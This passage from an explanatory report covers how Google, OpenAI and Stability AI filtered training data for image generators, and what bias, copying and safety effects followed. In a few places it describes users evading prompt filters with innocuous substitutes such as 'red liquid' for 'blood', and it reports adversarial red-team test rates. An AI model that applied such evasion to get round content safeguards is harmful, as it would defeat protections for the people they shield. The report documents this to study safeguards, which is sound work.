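The rise is too consistent across the files to be chance, but a comparison of two datasets can't establish that scale caused it. A random tenth of LAION-2B-en would have about the same rate as the whole, so having more pairs does not by itself make a dataset more hateful. The rate depends on which pairs the builders add. Birhane and colleagues suggest two explanations. LAION had lowered its CLIP cut-off for English captions from 0.3 to 0.28, and it may have drawn on worse parts of Common Crawl. Because LAION published every pair's similarity score, a recount limited to pairs above 0.3 could help separate the two explanations. The evidence supports the claim that the way LAION expanded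 its dataset let in a slightly higher share of hateful content, which is narrower than the paper's claim that "scale exacerbates hateful content".

The classifier also adds uncertainty. Hateful captions are so rare that a few false alarms can outnumber them. If pysentimiento wrongly flagged one harmless caption in 500, this alone would produce a rate of 0.2%, more than half of what the researchers measured. People would disagree about whether the caption about Biden is hateful, since it could be a newspaper headline. Other hate-speech classifiers have rated tweets in African-American English as abusive far more often than other tweets, and Birhane and colleagues know of no research on how pysentimiento handles varieties of English. Pysentimiento also can't detect a neutral caption that becomes racist next to a particular picture. Errors like these affect both datasets, so the comparison between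 them is more trustworthy than either rate. But if LAION-2B-en simply had more political headlines, its rate would rise even if it contained no more hate. The researchers asked others to repeat the test with different classifiers.

Birhane and colleagues also checked whether filtering by LAION's NSFW score, which depends only on the image, would remove the hateful text. Among pairs with an NSFW score of 0.5 or more, about 6.25% of captions scored above 0.5 for hate, compared with 0.24% of the rest. But only about 3% of the dataset's images score that high for NSFW content, so removing them would leave roughly half of the hateful captions in place. Some of the remaining captions described sexual violence against women but were paired with inoffensive pictures. They therefore recommend that dataset builders publish scores from several text and image classifiers.

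Later research has looked more at stereotypes than at slurs. Girrbach and colleagues cite work in which larger datasets amplified harmful stereotypes, such as labeling Black and Latino men "criminal". They annotated the people in all of LAION-400M because most earlier audits had covered only part of LAION's data or only its text.

### Why Google withheld Imagen

Saharia and colleagues released neither Imagen's code nor a public demo, and gave three kinds of reasons.

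"Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding", the paper that introduced Imagen, gives the training data as one reason for withholding the model. It cites the 2021 audit, whose findings informed the judgment that Imagen was "not suitable for public use at this time". It also warns other developers against putting text-to-image models into products without paying close attention to the training data.

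Imagen's developers were also worried about misuse, particularly harassment and misinformation, and said they would look for a way to let outsiders examine such models without giving everyone access.

Finally, Imagen depicted people poorly. When raters were asked which of two images looked more real, they chose Imagen's over an actual photograph 39.5% of the time overall, and 43.9% when the captions mentioned no people (50% would be a tie). Small internal tests suggested that the model tended to give people lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. The team also found social and cultural biases in images of activities, events and objects. They call these tests preliminary and give no figures.

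The audit was therefore one reason among several, and Saharia and colleagues don't say whether Google would have released Imagen if the audit had not happened. Still, the outside audit clearly influenced a large company's decision, even though it covered less than half of the training data. Google could have dropped LAION-400M and retrained Imagen on the internal pairs, which outnumber those OpenAI used for CLIP, but Saharia and colleagues write that they did not directly address the data problems in this work.

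Birhane and colleagues accuse Google of following a template in its papers on Imagen and Parti: each describes the training data in a few lines, cites other people's audits in a later section, and never explains where the data came from. The criticism is fair for the internal datasets. But Google also gave the problems with its training data as a reason for withholding Imagen, which it probably would not have done if it had only wanted to hide them.

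### What Google has disclosed since

Google later released other versions of Imagen. *Imagen 4 is now available in the Gemini API* (Fortin, Vernade and Odoom, 2025) announced that outside developers could use Imagen 4 from June 2025. Google also makes image models called Nano Banana, which are based on Gemini, its general-purpose AI model. The first came out in August 2025 and the more advanced Nano Banana Pro that November, according to *Nano Banana 2* (Raisinghani, 2026). Nano Banana 3 followed on December 8, 2026. It is open to all Gemini users aged 18 and older, according to *Google launches Nano Banana 3 with precise image editing* (Keverenge, 2026).

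Google describes its filters in documents called model cards. In Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025), the company lists five steps:

- removing unsafe, violent or low-quality images
- removing AI-generated images
- removing duplicates and giving similar images less weight
- adding captions written by Gemini
- filtering captions that are unsafe or contain personal information

The last two address weaknesses that the auditors found. A caption filter can catch a slur beside a harmless picture, and a caption that Gemini writes from the image won't contain search terms from a pornographic site. But the new captions may not replace the old ones. The technical report *Imagen 3* (2024), which covers the previous version, describes pairing each image with both its original caption, from alt text or other sources, and synthetic captions.

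Google's model card for Imagen 4 omits where the images came from, how many there were, what counted as unsafe, and how much the filters removed or missed. Google reports, without giving figures, that Imagen 4 did as well as or better than Imagen 3 in safety tests during development. Although Google released Imagen 4 and withheld the original Imagen, it disclosed more about the original's training data in 2022, when it named LAION and gave the number of image-caption pairs.

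The cards for the Nano Banana models contain even less. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), which covers Nano Banana Pro, lists "dataset filtering" as a safety measure and refers readers to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* for everything else about the data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), which covers Nano Banana 2, refers readers to Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which also refers them to the Gemini 3 Pro card. According to that card, Google filters harmful content, including pornography, violence and material that violates CSAM laws, "on a case-by-case basis". This doesn't establish whether Google checks every image for CSAM.

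The EU's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data on an official template. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece, criticized Google for releasing Gemini 3 with only a very brief description in its model card. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), dated July 2, covers Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2. In the parts of the template for large public datasets and the most relevant websites, Google names none and refers to "educational, government, legal, and research sectors". Readers can't tell from this whether any LAION data is still in use. In the section on removing illegal content, Google writes that its process "may involve" filtering out pornography, violence and CSAM.

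Abeba Birhane, the lead author of both LAION audits, now heads a research group that checks these summaries. ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* names her as the group's founder. Its grading method, which Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) set out in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, has separate marks for transparency and usefulness, from A+ down to F. These are some of the grades on the group's web page, *GPAI Training Transparency*, for summaries that cover image models:

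| Summary | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIBO | Bria AI | B+ | A+ |
| FLUX.3 | Black Forest Labs | B | C |
| Firefly | Adobe | C+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro family | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT Images 2.0 | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Midjourney models | Midjourney | D | D+ |

Google's grades are middling, and Bria AI's show that a developer can provide much more information using the same template. The AI Accountability Lab also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it found none. They include Imagen 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (the original Nano Banana).

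## DALL-E 2: filtering out violence and sex, and the side effects

Google did not release Imagen, but OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to a limited group of users in April 2022 and then invited more. To make wider access safer, OpenAI had removed violent and sexual images from the training data. In a blog post that year, it explained how it built the filter, roughly how much the filter removed, and what side effects followed. One side effect, which OpenAI had not expected, was that a model trained on the filtered data generated fewer images of women.

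OpenAI trained DALL-E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. The company has not released the images, so outsiders can't check its figures, but its account of the data is much more detailed than Google's for Imagen.

### How OpenAI built the filter

The filter uses image classifiers for two categories, graphic violence and sexual content. For each category, the team first wrote a specification of what to catch. This matters because it isn't clear from the word "violence" alone whether to remove a boxing match or a painting of the crucifixion. The team then gathered a few hundred example images that did and did not fit the specification. LAION, by comparison, trained its NSFW classifier on about 682,000 images.

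A classifier trained on a few hundred images makes many mistakes, and people can't label hundreds of millions more to improve it. OpenAI therefore used active learning, in which the classifier's current mistakes determine which images people label next. The company used one method to reduce false alarms and another to reduce misses.

The team set the threshold so that the classifier caught nearly all harmful images but also flagged many harmless ones. To reduce these false alarms, people labeled images from the flagged pile, most of which were harmless, and the team used the labels to train the next version of the classifier. If the classifier kept flagging beach photographs, for example, training it on a batch of them labeled "harmless" would help it distinguish swimsuits from nudity. Labelers also saw fewer disturbing pictures this way. But the method couldn't uncover harmful images that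 the classifier had missed, because nobody looked at the unflagged pile.

To find harmful images that the classifier missed, OpenAI started from those it had already labeled. It trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, each on a different part of the labeled set, and tested each version on the rest. The versions tended to miss certain harmful images that they had not trained on. Software then searched the unlabeled collection for pictures that looked similar to these, and people labeled the results. For example, if most of the violent examples were in color and the classifier kept missing black-and-white photographs of battlefields, the search would find more old war photographs, and the next version would learn to catch them. OpenAI ran the training and the search on many processors at once, which cut this step from hours or days to minutes.

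The search can only find images that resemble something a person has already labeled as harmful. Both methods can miss a kind of violent picture that looks like none of the labeled examples.

Finally, OpenAI ran the finished classifiers over the whole dataset with a threshold that favored recall over precision, so they also removed many harmless images. OpenAI accepted this loss because it is much easier to train a model further on wrongly removed images later than to make it forget something it has learned.

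The filter removed about 5% of the dataset. Most of the removed images did not violate OpenAI's content policy. OpenAI did not publish the filter's recall, so we don't know how many violent and sexual images stayed in.

To test whether filtering worked, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the unfiltered data and the other on the filtered data. When users asked for explicit or graphic pictures, the filtered model generally produced less of this content. This is good evidence that the filter caused the difference, since the models were otherwise identical. However, OpenAI's post reports only a reduction and gives no numbers.

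### Why the filtered model drew fewer women

OpenAI also gave both models the prompt "a ceo". The unfiltered model drew more men than women, which the company attributed mostly to the training data. The filtered model drew almost only men.

To find out whether this was part of a wider pattern, the team counted words in the captions before and after filtering. The filter used only the images, but removing an image also removed its caption, so the changes in word counts roughly show what was filtered out. "Woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. Both figures are higher than the 5% of images removed overall, which suggests that the filter was more likely to remove pictures of people than other pictures.

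These percentages seem too small to explain the result for "a ceo". If a dataset had equal numbers of men and women, losing 14% of the women and 6% of the men would leave about 48 women for every 52 men. The loss may have been larger among pictures relevant to this prompt, such as studio portraits of women in business clothes. Classifier-free guidance, which gives the caption more weight, may also have magnified the imbalance. OpenAI did not report how many captions mentioned CEOs or how many pictures it generated, so the cause of the result remains uncertain.

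OpenAI proposed two possible reasons why filtering removed more images of women than of men. The dataset may show women in sexual contexts more often than men, in which case even a perfect filter would remove more images of women. Or the way the team defined the categories or trained the classifiers may have biased them, so that they flag harmless pictures of women more often than those of men.

Checking a sample of the removed images by hand could separate these causes. If the removed pictures of women were mostly sexual, the cause would be the dataset, and if they were mostly harmless, it would be the classifiers. OpenAI didn't report such a check, but its statement that most of the removed images broke no rules suggests that false alarms were a large part of the problem. The causes may also be connected, since sexualized pictures of women in the data can bias a classifier that learns from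 them.

### Reweighting the remaining images

OpenAI wanted to keep the filter without making the model more biased than one trained on the unfiltered data, so it gave some of the remaining images more weight in training.

Let u(x) be how common images like x are in the unfiltered data, and f(x) how common they are in the filtered data. Without any correction, a kind of image influences a model trained on the filtered data in proportion to f(x). To give it the influence it would have had before filtering, the training program has to multiply the error for each image by

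w(x) = u(x) / f(x)

because f(x) × u(x) / f(x) = u(x).

Nobody can measure u(x) and f(x) directly for a photograph, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. OpenAI drew images from both datasets, in equal numbers, and trained a classifier to guess which dataset each image came from. With equal numbers, the probabilities it should arrive at are

P(unfiltered | image) = u(x) / (u(x) + f(x))

P(filtered | image) = f(x) / (u(x) + f(x))

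Dividing the first by the second leaves u(x) / f(x), which is the weight:

w = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.8 of coming from the unfiltered data, its weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so it counts as much in training as four images with a weight of 1.

OpenAI illustrates the idea with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. The filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. With 100 of each to start with, the calculation is:

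| | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 100 | 100 |
| Images after filtering | 50 | 25 |
| Share before filtering, u | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share after filtering, f | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Weight, u / f | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Images × weight | 37.5 | 37.5 |

OpenAI's example doubles the weight of each dog image and leaves the cat images unchanged, so that dogs and cats count equally overall again.

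The method works only if the classifier is fairly inaccurate. If it learned exactly which images the filter removes, reweighting would change nothing. After a 5% cut, every remaining image makes up a larger share of the data by the same factor, so u / f would be 0.95 for all of them. OpenAI therefore used a very simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model. It could recognize broad kinds of image that the filter tended to remove, but not whether the filter would remove a particular one. Portraits of women might then get a higher weight as a group.

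When OpenAI trained the filtered GLIDE model further with these weights, its pictures became much more like the unfiltered model's on the prompts that had revealed the bias. OpenAI also repeated the word count, counting each caption according to its image's weight. The frequencies of most of the words it checked moved closer to their original values. One of the words "man" and "woman" ended up 1% less frequent than before filtering and the other 1% more frequent, but it is unclear which is which because the post is inconsistent about their order.

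Reweighting can't bring back a kind of image that the filter removed completely, because there are no examples left to weight. It also gives the most weight to the remaining images that most resemble the removed ones, which partly counteracts the filter. OpenAI did not say whether the reweighted model produced more explicit pictures than the model trained on filtered data without reweighting.

Even perfect reweighting would only make the model as biased as the unfiltered one, which already drew more men than women for "a ceo". OpenAI addressed the remaining bias in the images users saw without changing the training data or the trained model. It added a step to the system around DALL-E 2 for prompts that describe a person, such as "firefighter", without giving a race or gender. According to OpenAI, users were then 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds,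 but it doesn't give the rates behind that figure.

### Copied images and near-duplicates

OpenAI made another large cut to the data to stop DALL-E 2 from copying its training images. Earlier internal versions had sometimes reproduced one exactly. Such copies can infringe copyright, and a copy of a private photograph can expose the person in it.

To measure how often a model copied its training images, OpenAI had it generate images from 50,000 captions in the training data. Software ranked the results by how closely they resembled the original images, and people inspected the top matches. They found a few hundred real copies, less than 1% of the results. Almost all were simple graphics, such as logos and icons, with little detail to learn, and all of them had near-duplicates in the training data. One example is a drawing of a clock showing one o'clock. The training data also contained the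 same clock showing two, three and so on.

Duplicates encourage copying because a diffusion model's early guesses are close to an average of the training images with similar captions. The average of a thousand different clocks is a blur, so the model has to fill in the details itself. It doesn't have to when the images are a thousand copies of one clock, because their average is that clock.

The obvious solution was to keep only one image from each group of near-duplicates. LAION's check for duplicates compared only web addresses, but OpenAI wanted to compare the pictures themselves. Comparing every pair among hundreds of millions of images would have taken hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons. The team instead sorted the images into 1,024 clusters of similar pictures and compared images only within each cluster. If the clusters are about the same size, this cuts the number of comparisons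 about a thousandfold.

In a test on a small part of the data, one round of clustering found 85% of all duplicate pairs, missing those split between two clusters. Clustering a different random sample of the images puts the boundaries in different places, so the team repeated the process five times and searched all five sets of clusters, which found 97% of the pairs. If each round had missed pairs independently, five rounds would have found more than 99.9%, so some pairs must be more likely than others to be split between clusters.

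Deduplication removed nearly a quarter of the dataset, about five times as much as the filter for violence and sex. OpenAI worried that this would make the model worse, since pictures of the same clock at different times might help it learn to draw the time. It trained one model on the full data and another on the deduplicated data, and human raters slightly preferred the one trained on deduplicated data.

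The team repeated the copying test with the same 50,000 captions and found no copies. It also compared each generated image with the entire training set, in case the model had copied an image from another caption, and found none. This is strong evidence that copying had become rare, but it doesn't prove that the rate was zero. If the model copied one image in 50,000, this test would still have about a one-in-three chance of finding nothing.

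In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues searched more intensively for copies in other diffusion models. They took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data, generated 500 images from each caption, and recovered about 100 training images, including photographs of real people. This supports OpenAI's view that duplicates matter, although the researchers had deliberately looked where duplicates were common. They also tried 500 unusual images on Google's Imagen, which reproduced three that occurred only once in its training data, so removing duplicates could not have prevented those copies. When they deduplicated a small dataset and trained a new model on it, the number of images they could recover fell from 1,280 to 986. Deduplication reduces copying but doesn't eliminate it, and a search that generates only one image per caption can miss the remaining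 copies.

### Why DALL-E 3 had a looser filter

OpenAI relaxed its strict filter a year after describing it. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which covers the next model's risks and safeguards, states that the training pairs came from public and licensed sources. OpenAI still tried to remove the most explicit sexual and violent images and some hate symbols. But it loosened the broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for particularly important kinds, such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery.

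OpenAI said it loosened the filters to keep more images for training and to reduce the model's bias against drawing women, who appeared disproportionately often in the sexual images the filters removed. The company repeated the two explanations it had given for DALL-E 2, and cited Birhane and colleagues' audit of LAION-400M as evidence that public image data sexualizes women.

This partly abandons the reasoning behind DALL-E 2's filter, which was to remove everything bad even if that meant losing much that was good. Narrower filters are a more direct remedy than reweighting because they keep harmless pictures of women in the data. They also leave in more material that is mildly sexual, and the company didn't say how much.

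An early version of DALL-E 3 could still produce nudity and sexual content. It also sometimes made suggestive pictures, most noticeably of women, from prompts that didn't ask for them, such as one describing a person enjoying a picnic in the park. The looser filter may have contributed, but we can't tell because OpenAI did not compare the model with one trained under the stricter filter.

OpenAI relied on later safeguards to catch what the model could still draw. ChatGPT can refuse or rewrite users' requests before passing them to DALL-E 3, and other software screens prompts using classifiers and lists of blocked words. Because users can get around text checks with harmless-sounding substitutes, such as "red liquid" for "blood", OpenAI also built a classifier that checks each finished picture for sexual content.

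The team first labeled images for this classifier by their prompts, counting an image as unsafe if a text filter had flagged its prompt. Many of these images were harmless, and the wrong labels made the classifier worse. The team corrected them with the help of a Microsoft image-checking service. Pictures in which only a small area was offensive were another problem. To teach the classifier to notice these, the team took 100,000 harmless pictures and replaced a fifth of each with a sexual image. In another copy of each picture, it filled the same area with a second harmless image, so that the classifier wouldn't learn to treat every pasted rectangle as a sign of unsafe content.

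The first version of the classifier caught one of 64 especially hard images, many of which had small offensive areas. The final version caught 50 but still missed 14. It also examined three overlapping parts of each image instead of only the center. Better labels and examples made the classifier more accurate on a larger test set too, where the share of harmless images it wrongly flagged fell from 22.3% to 10.4% while recall hardly changed.

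When this classifier flags a picture, the system runs the prompt again and uses the classifier to steer the new picture away from sexual content. In tests with prompts chosen to provoke unrequested sexual images, the released version of DALL-E 3 produced them 0.7% of the time.

### What OpenAI has disclosed since

In March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator as part of its GPT-4o model. The generator is autoregressive, meaning it builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence, rather than by diffusion. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o image generation* says the company trained it on online images and text together. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's GPT-4o model gets image generation update* reports that OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal the data were publicly available or came from partners such as the stock-photo company Shutterstock.

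OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) doesn't describe any filtering of the training data, but it does report how often the model drew men. OpenAI tested GPT-4o and DALL-E 3 with prompts such as "a doctor" and "a happy person". When the prompt was for one person, DALL-E 3 drew men 86% of the time and GPT-4o 79%. For just over half of these prompts, GPT-4o drew the same gender in all 20 attempts.

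The figure for DALL-E 3 is surprising because the model's system card had reported that it tended to draw people who were white, young and female. The two results come from different prompts, and the earlier prompts were based largely on what early users had asked for. OpenAI had also changed how ChatGPT rewrote prompts in the meantime. Neither result isolates the effect of the training data, so they don't show whether the looser filter reduced the bias that OpenAI had found in 2022.

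The addendum also shows that safeguards on a finished model involve the same trade-off as data filters. In tests based on outsiders' attempts to get around the rules, blocking prompts and finished images kept the system from producing forbidden content in 95.5% of cases. Letting ChatGPT refuse requests as well raised this to 97.1%, but reduced the share of acceptable requests that the system fulfilled from 94.1% to 85.6%.

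OpenAI's system cards have had much less to say about data filters since DALL-E 3:

| Model | Year | What OpenAI's main safety document says about filtering the data |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 2022 | Categories, method, share removed, effect on caption words |
| DALL-E 3 | 2023 | Broad filters loosened and narrower ones added, without amounts |
| GPT-4o image generation | 2025 | Nothing |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | April 2026 | Nothing |
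| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | September 2026 | One paragraph, without thresholds or amounts |

The DALL-E 2 row refers to the blog post. OpenAI has also published a summary of the training data for Images 2.0 under the EU's AI Act. The AI Accountability Lab graded that summary D+ for usefulness.

The paragraph in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists public internet data, data from partners, and material from users and OpenAI's trainers and researchers. According to the card, OpenAI uses software to reduce personal information in the data, and safety classifiers "to help prevent or reduce" the use of harmful content, including sexual content involving minors. The paragraph doesn't cover what the classifiers miss, or whether the filter still removes more images of women than of men.

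OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test of 3,112 images generated from prompts designed to make the model break the rules. In standard mode, 685 of them (22%) did so. Checks on the prompts and the finished images caught 658 of the 685, leaving 27 that a user would have seen. The model could therefore still draw forbidden pictures, whatever filtering OpenAI did. Such pictures weren't necessarily in the training data, because a model can combine harmless things into a harmful image.

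In a similar test of the more capable version of Images 2.5, OpenAI found that 1.09% of the prompts led to a forbidden image that a user would have seen, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. The difference was too small to rule out chance. Among sexual prompts, 0.52% led to such an image. The safeguards blocked the prompt or the resulting image in 89.1% of these cases, and the model produced an acceptable picture in only 10.4%.

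Real users rarely write such prompts, so these rates do not apply to ordinary use. But people now create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), the company's November 4 announcement of a newer model.

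## Stable Diffusion: open models trained with and without a nudity filter

Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters, run them on a home computer and alter them. OpenAI, by contrast, runs its image generators on its own servers, so when it replaces a model, its users get the new one. The CompVis research group at LMU Munich, the company Runway and Stability AI developed the first versions of Stable Diffusion in 2022 and trained them without a filter for sexual images. Stability AI used a strict filter for version 2.0 that November, then loosened it in December for version 2.1 after users complained about the results.

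### Versions 1.1 to 1.5

The developers started with the English part of LAION-5B and moved on to smaller, better-looking selections. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion*, a model card on a popular site for sharing AI models, lists the data up to version 1.4, and Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* adds the last version. Version 1.5 went through these stages:

| Stage | Training data | Steps |
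|---|---|---|
| 1.1, low resolution | The whole English part (2.32 billion pairs) | 237,000 |
| 1.1, higher resolution | 170 million pairs with images of at least 1024 × 1024 pixels | 194,000 |
| 1.2 | English pairs with an aesthetic score above 5 and a watermark probability below 0.5 | 515,000 |
| 1.5 | "LAION-Aesthetics v2 5+", a similar selection | 595,000 |

The aesthetic score is a program's estimate of how attractive people would find an image. None of the stages has a cut-off for the NSFW score. The developers took the watermark probability from LAION's metadata, so they could just as easily have used its NSFW scores to remove probable pornography. David Thiel of Stanford told Hendrix that even images with NSFW scores above 0.9 stayed in the training data.

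The developers relied instead on checking the finished pictures. The card for version 1.5 warns that the training data contains adult material and that the model needs additional safety mechanisms before anyone uses it in a product. It recommends the Safety Checker, which compares the embedding of each generated picture with a hidden list of sexual concepts. This program is separate from the model, and people who run the model on their own computers don't have to use it.

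### Version 2.0 and the cut-off of 0.1

Stability AI trained version 2.0 from scratch. According to its *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the company kept only images with an aesthetic score of at least 4.5 and set the NSFW cut-off at 0.1, which the card describes as conservative. LAION used a cut-off of 0.5 for its own tags.

If the scores were accurate probabilities, 85% of the images scoring 0.15 would be harmless, and a cut-off of 0.1 would discard them all. Many of these are probably pictures of people with some bare skin. The examples and scores below are invented, but they show how much the choice of cut-off matters:

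| Image | NSFW score | Version 2.0 (cut-off 0.1) | Version 2.1 (cut-off 0.98) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty kitchen | 0.01 | Kept | Kept |
| Swimmer on a starting block | 0.20 | Removed | Kept |
| Photograph of a breast examination | 0.70 | Removed | Kept |
| Erotic photograph | 0.95 | Removed | Kept |
| Explicit pornography | 0.995 | Removed | Removed |

Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter for 2.0 "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". It did not give a figure or report whether the filter removed more women than men, as OpenAI's had. In the same release note, the company credited the new dataset with better pictures of buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes, subjects that a nudity filter rarely affects.

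### Version 2.1 and the cut-off of 0.98

For version 2.1, Stability AI trained version 2.0 further with the cut-off raised to 0.98. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* lists 220,000 extra steps for the lower-resolution model. Stability AI had trained version 2.0 for 1.4 million steps on the strictly filtered images, so only about 14% of the total training used the looser filter. The higher-resolution model was trained for another 55,000 steps with the cut-off at 0.1 and then 155,000 with it at 0.98, according to Microsoft's copy of its model card.

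Stability AI said it had listened to its users and wanted fewer false positives. It also said the new filter "still stripped out adult content", but this is only partly true, because the filter keeps pictures that the classifier scores as 95% likely to be sexual.

### How users responded

Artnet News' *A Top A.I. Art Generator's Latest Version Prohibits Mimicking Work* reported that some users called version 2.0 censorship. They were angry that the model was worse at drawing nudity and at imitating named artists and celebrities. Only the change in nudity came from filtering the data. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, attributed the other changes to how the new model encoded text, according to Fortune (2022). Stability AI had replaced OpenAI's CLIP with a new text encoder, OpenCLIP.

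A moderator of Unstable Diffusion, an online community for making sexual images with AI, argued in The Decoder that nobody restricts what an artist can draw with a brush, so nobody should restrict these tools either. Mostaque replied that none of the critics could explain why releasing a model trained on both pornography and images of children would make sense. He told users that the company had to choose between letting people generate pornography and letting them generate images of children.

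Mostaque's concern was composition, a model's ability to combine things it has only seen separately. In a 2024 case study for Partnership on AI, the child-safety organization Thorn calls version 1.5 a uniquely high risk, both for this reason and because of the CSAM in its training data. Composition is a good argument for the filter in 2.0, but it also counts against 2.1, because raising the cut-off to 0.98 brought back some of the sexual images that Mostaque had wanted to keep apart from images of children. The release note doesn't discuss this.

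Many people kept using the unfiltered model. The Stanford report of December 2023 called version 1.5 the "most popular model for generating explicit imagery", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. In August 2024, almost two years after version 2.0 came out, 1.5 was still the most popular image generator on Hugging Face, with more than 6 million downloads in a month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). The download count doesn't show what people wanted the model for. People with no interest in nudity also had a reason to stay with 1.5, because thousands of other models and many free tools were built around it.

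### What the filtered versions could still draw

The filter used for version 2.0 had a strict cut-off, but it reduced nudity without eliminating it. In 2023, Rohit Gandikota and colleagues ran versions 1.4 and 2.0 on 4,703 user-written prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A nudity detector flagged exposed body parts 796 times in images from version 1.4 and 417 times in images from version 2.0. The detector isn't perfect, and the two models also have different text encoders, so the filter may not account for the whole difference.

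Some sexual images probably stayed in the data because the classifier mistakenly gave them low scores. A model can also draw a nude by combining what it has learned from swimwear, statues and medical pictures. Stability AI describes the filter as a partial remedy in its model card for 2.0. In its release notes (copy hosted on GitLink), it advises against using the 2.x models in products without additional safety mechanisms.

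### Did the filter make people look worse?

Many users believed that the nudity filter had made Stable Diffusion 2.0 worse at drawing people. When 2.1 came out, Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for AI developers, wrote that the "overly aggressive" filter had left fewer humans in the training data, which hurt 2.0's images of both clothed and nude people. Stability AI agreed that the data contained fewer people and that users "had to work harder to get similar results". It said that 2.1 drew anatomy and hands better.

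The evidence for this is weak, because Stability AI changed several things at once. Version 2.0 had a new text encoder as well as a filter, and the company said people got much better results within days, once they had learned new ways to write prompts. This suggests that some of the trouble came from the encoder. Version 2.1 had a looser filter, but also more data and more training, so its improvement can't be attributed to the filter alone. The model cards for 1.5 and 2.0 also contain the same warning that "faces and people in general may not be generated properly", although 1.5 had no filter. Stability AI published no comparison of models that differed only in their filters, like the two OpenAI had trained for GLIDE.

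Users who blamed the filter made two different claims: that a model has to learn from nudes to draw bodies well, as art students do, and that the filter discarded too many ordinary pictures of people. Stability AI's account supports only the second, and a more accurate classifier could keep those pictures without letting in any pornography.

In June 2024, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew badly deformed people lying on grass, and users again blamed the removal of nudity from the training data. Stability AI later conceded that the model had not fully met its standards, but that doesn't establish what caused the deformities.

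### Why a filter has less effect on an open model

Mostaque also told his critics that they could train version 2.0 on sexual images themselves. Some users already thought so. One user quoted by Creative Bloq told others not to panic, because people would soon be using the model to make nude pictures of celebrities.

Further training builds on what the model has already learned, so it takes much less data and computing power than the original training. Stability AI used about 200,000 hours of processor time for version 2.0, but Thiel told Hendrix that people can do additional training at home. Version 2.1 is an example of how further training on less filtered data changes a filtered model. The filter therefore limits what an open model can draw at release, but anyone can later undo part of its effect. It is still useful because many people use a model without changing it, and adding sexual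 material takes deliberate effort.

Because version 1.5 was an open model, Stability AI also couldn't disable the copies people had already downloaded. A later model trained on filtered data reduces harm only if people use it, and those who want explicit images have the least reason to switch.

### What hosts have done about version 1.5

The websites that distribute a model can at least make it harder to find. The Stanford report called on them, where feasible, to stop offering models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had no added safety measures. Thiel also told Hendrix that researchers still needed to study how the training data had affected 1.5, which would require some controlled access.

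An earlier request to take down Stable Diffusion 1.5 concerned ownership. Hugging Face received it after Runway published the model there in October 2022, and marked the model as having disputed rights. In the discussion thread *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff asked Runway and Stability AI to explain themselves publicly, and the model stayed up.

Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 in late August 2024. A few days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company why the model was still available. ABC News reports that Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, told IEEE Spectrum that it had not taken it down, and Stability AI said that it had neither released nor maintained version 1.5.

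By September 7, a community account had put a copy on the same site, Hugging Face, where it had 2.36 million monthly downloads in November 2025. Stability AI's pages for versions 2.0 and 2.1 later disappeared from the site too, without a public explanation, and users directed one another to unofficial copies.

Civitai, a site for sharing image models, never removed version 1.5. In 2024 it told IEEE Spectrum that it didn't know what data the model was trained on and would take it down only if there was evidence of misuse. By then the Stanford report had been public for eight months, and the model card named the LAION subsets.

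Stability AI later tried to control how people use its models through its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which took effect on July 31 of that year. The policy also applies to people who run the models on their own computers, where the company has little means of checking. According to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), the policy prohibits sexually explicit content. Civitai responded by removing fewer than 6,000 images and withdrawing the company's newer models, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, from its online generator. The ban therefore affected models that few people used for explicit images. Version 1.5, which was trained without a nudity filter and has an older license, remained "fully usable" for such images.

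A model removed from one site can reappear on another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that Hugging Face hosted more than 5,000 models that users had uploaded there after Civitai banned them.

### What open-weight developers disclose now

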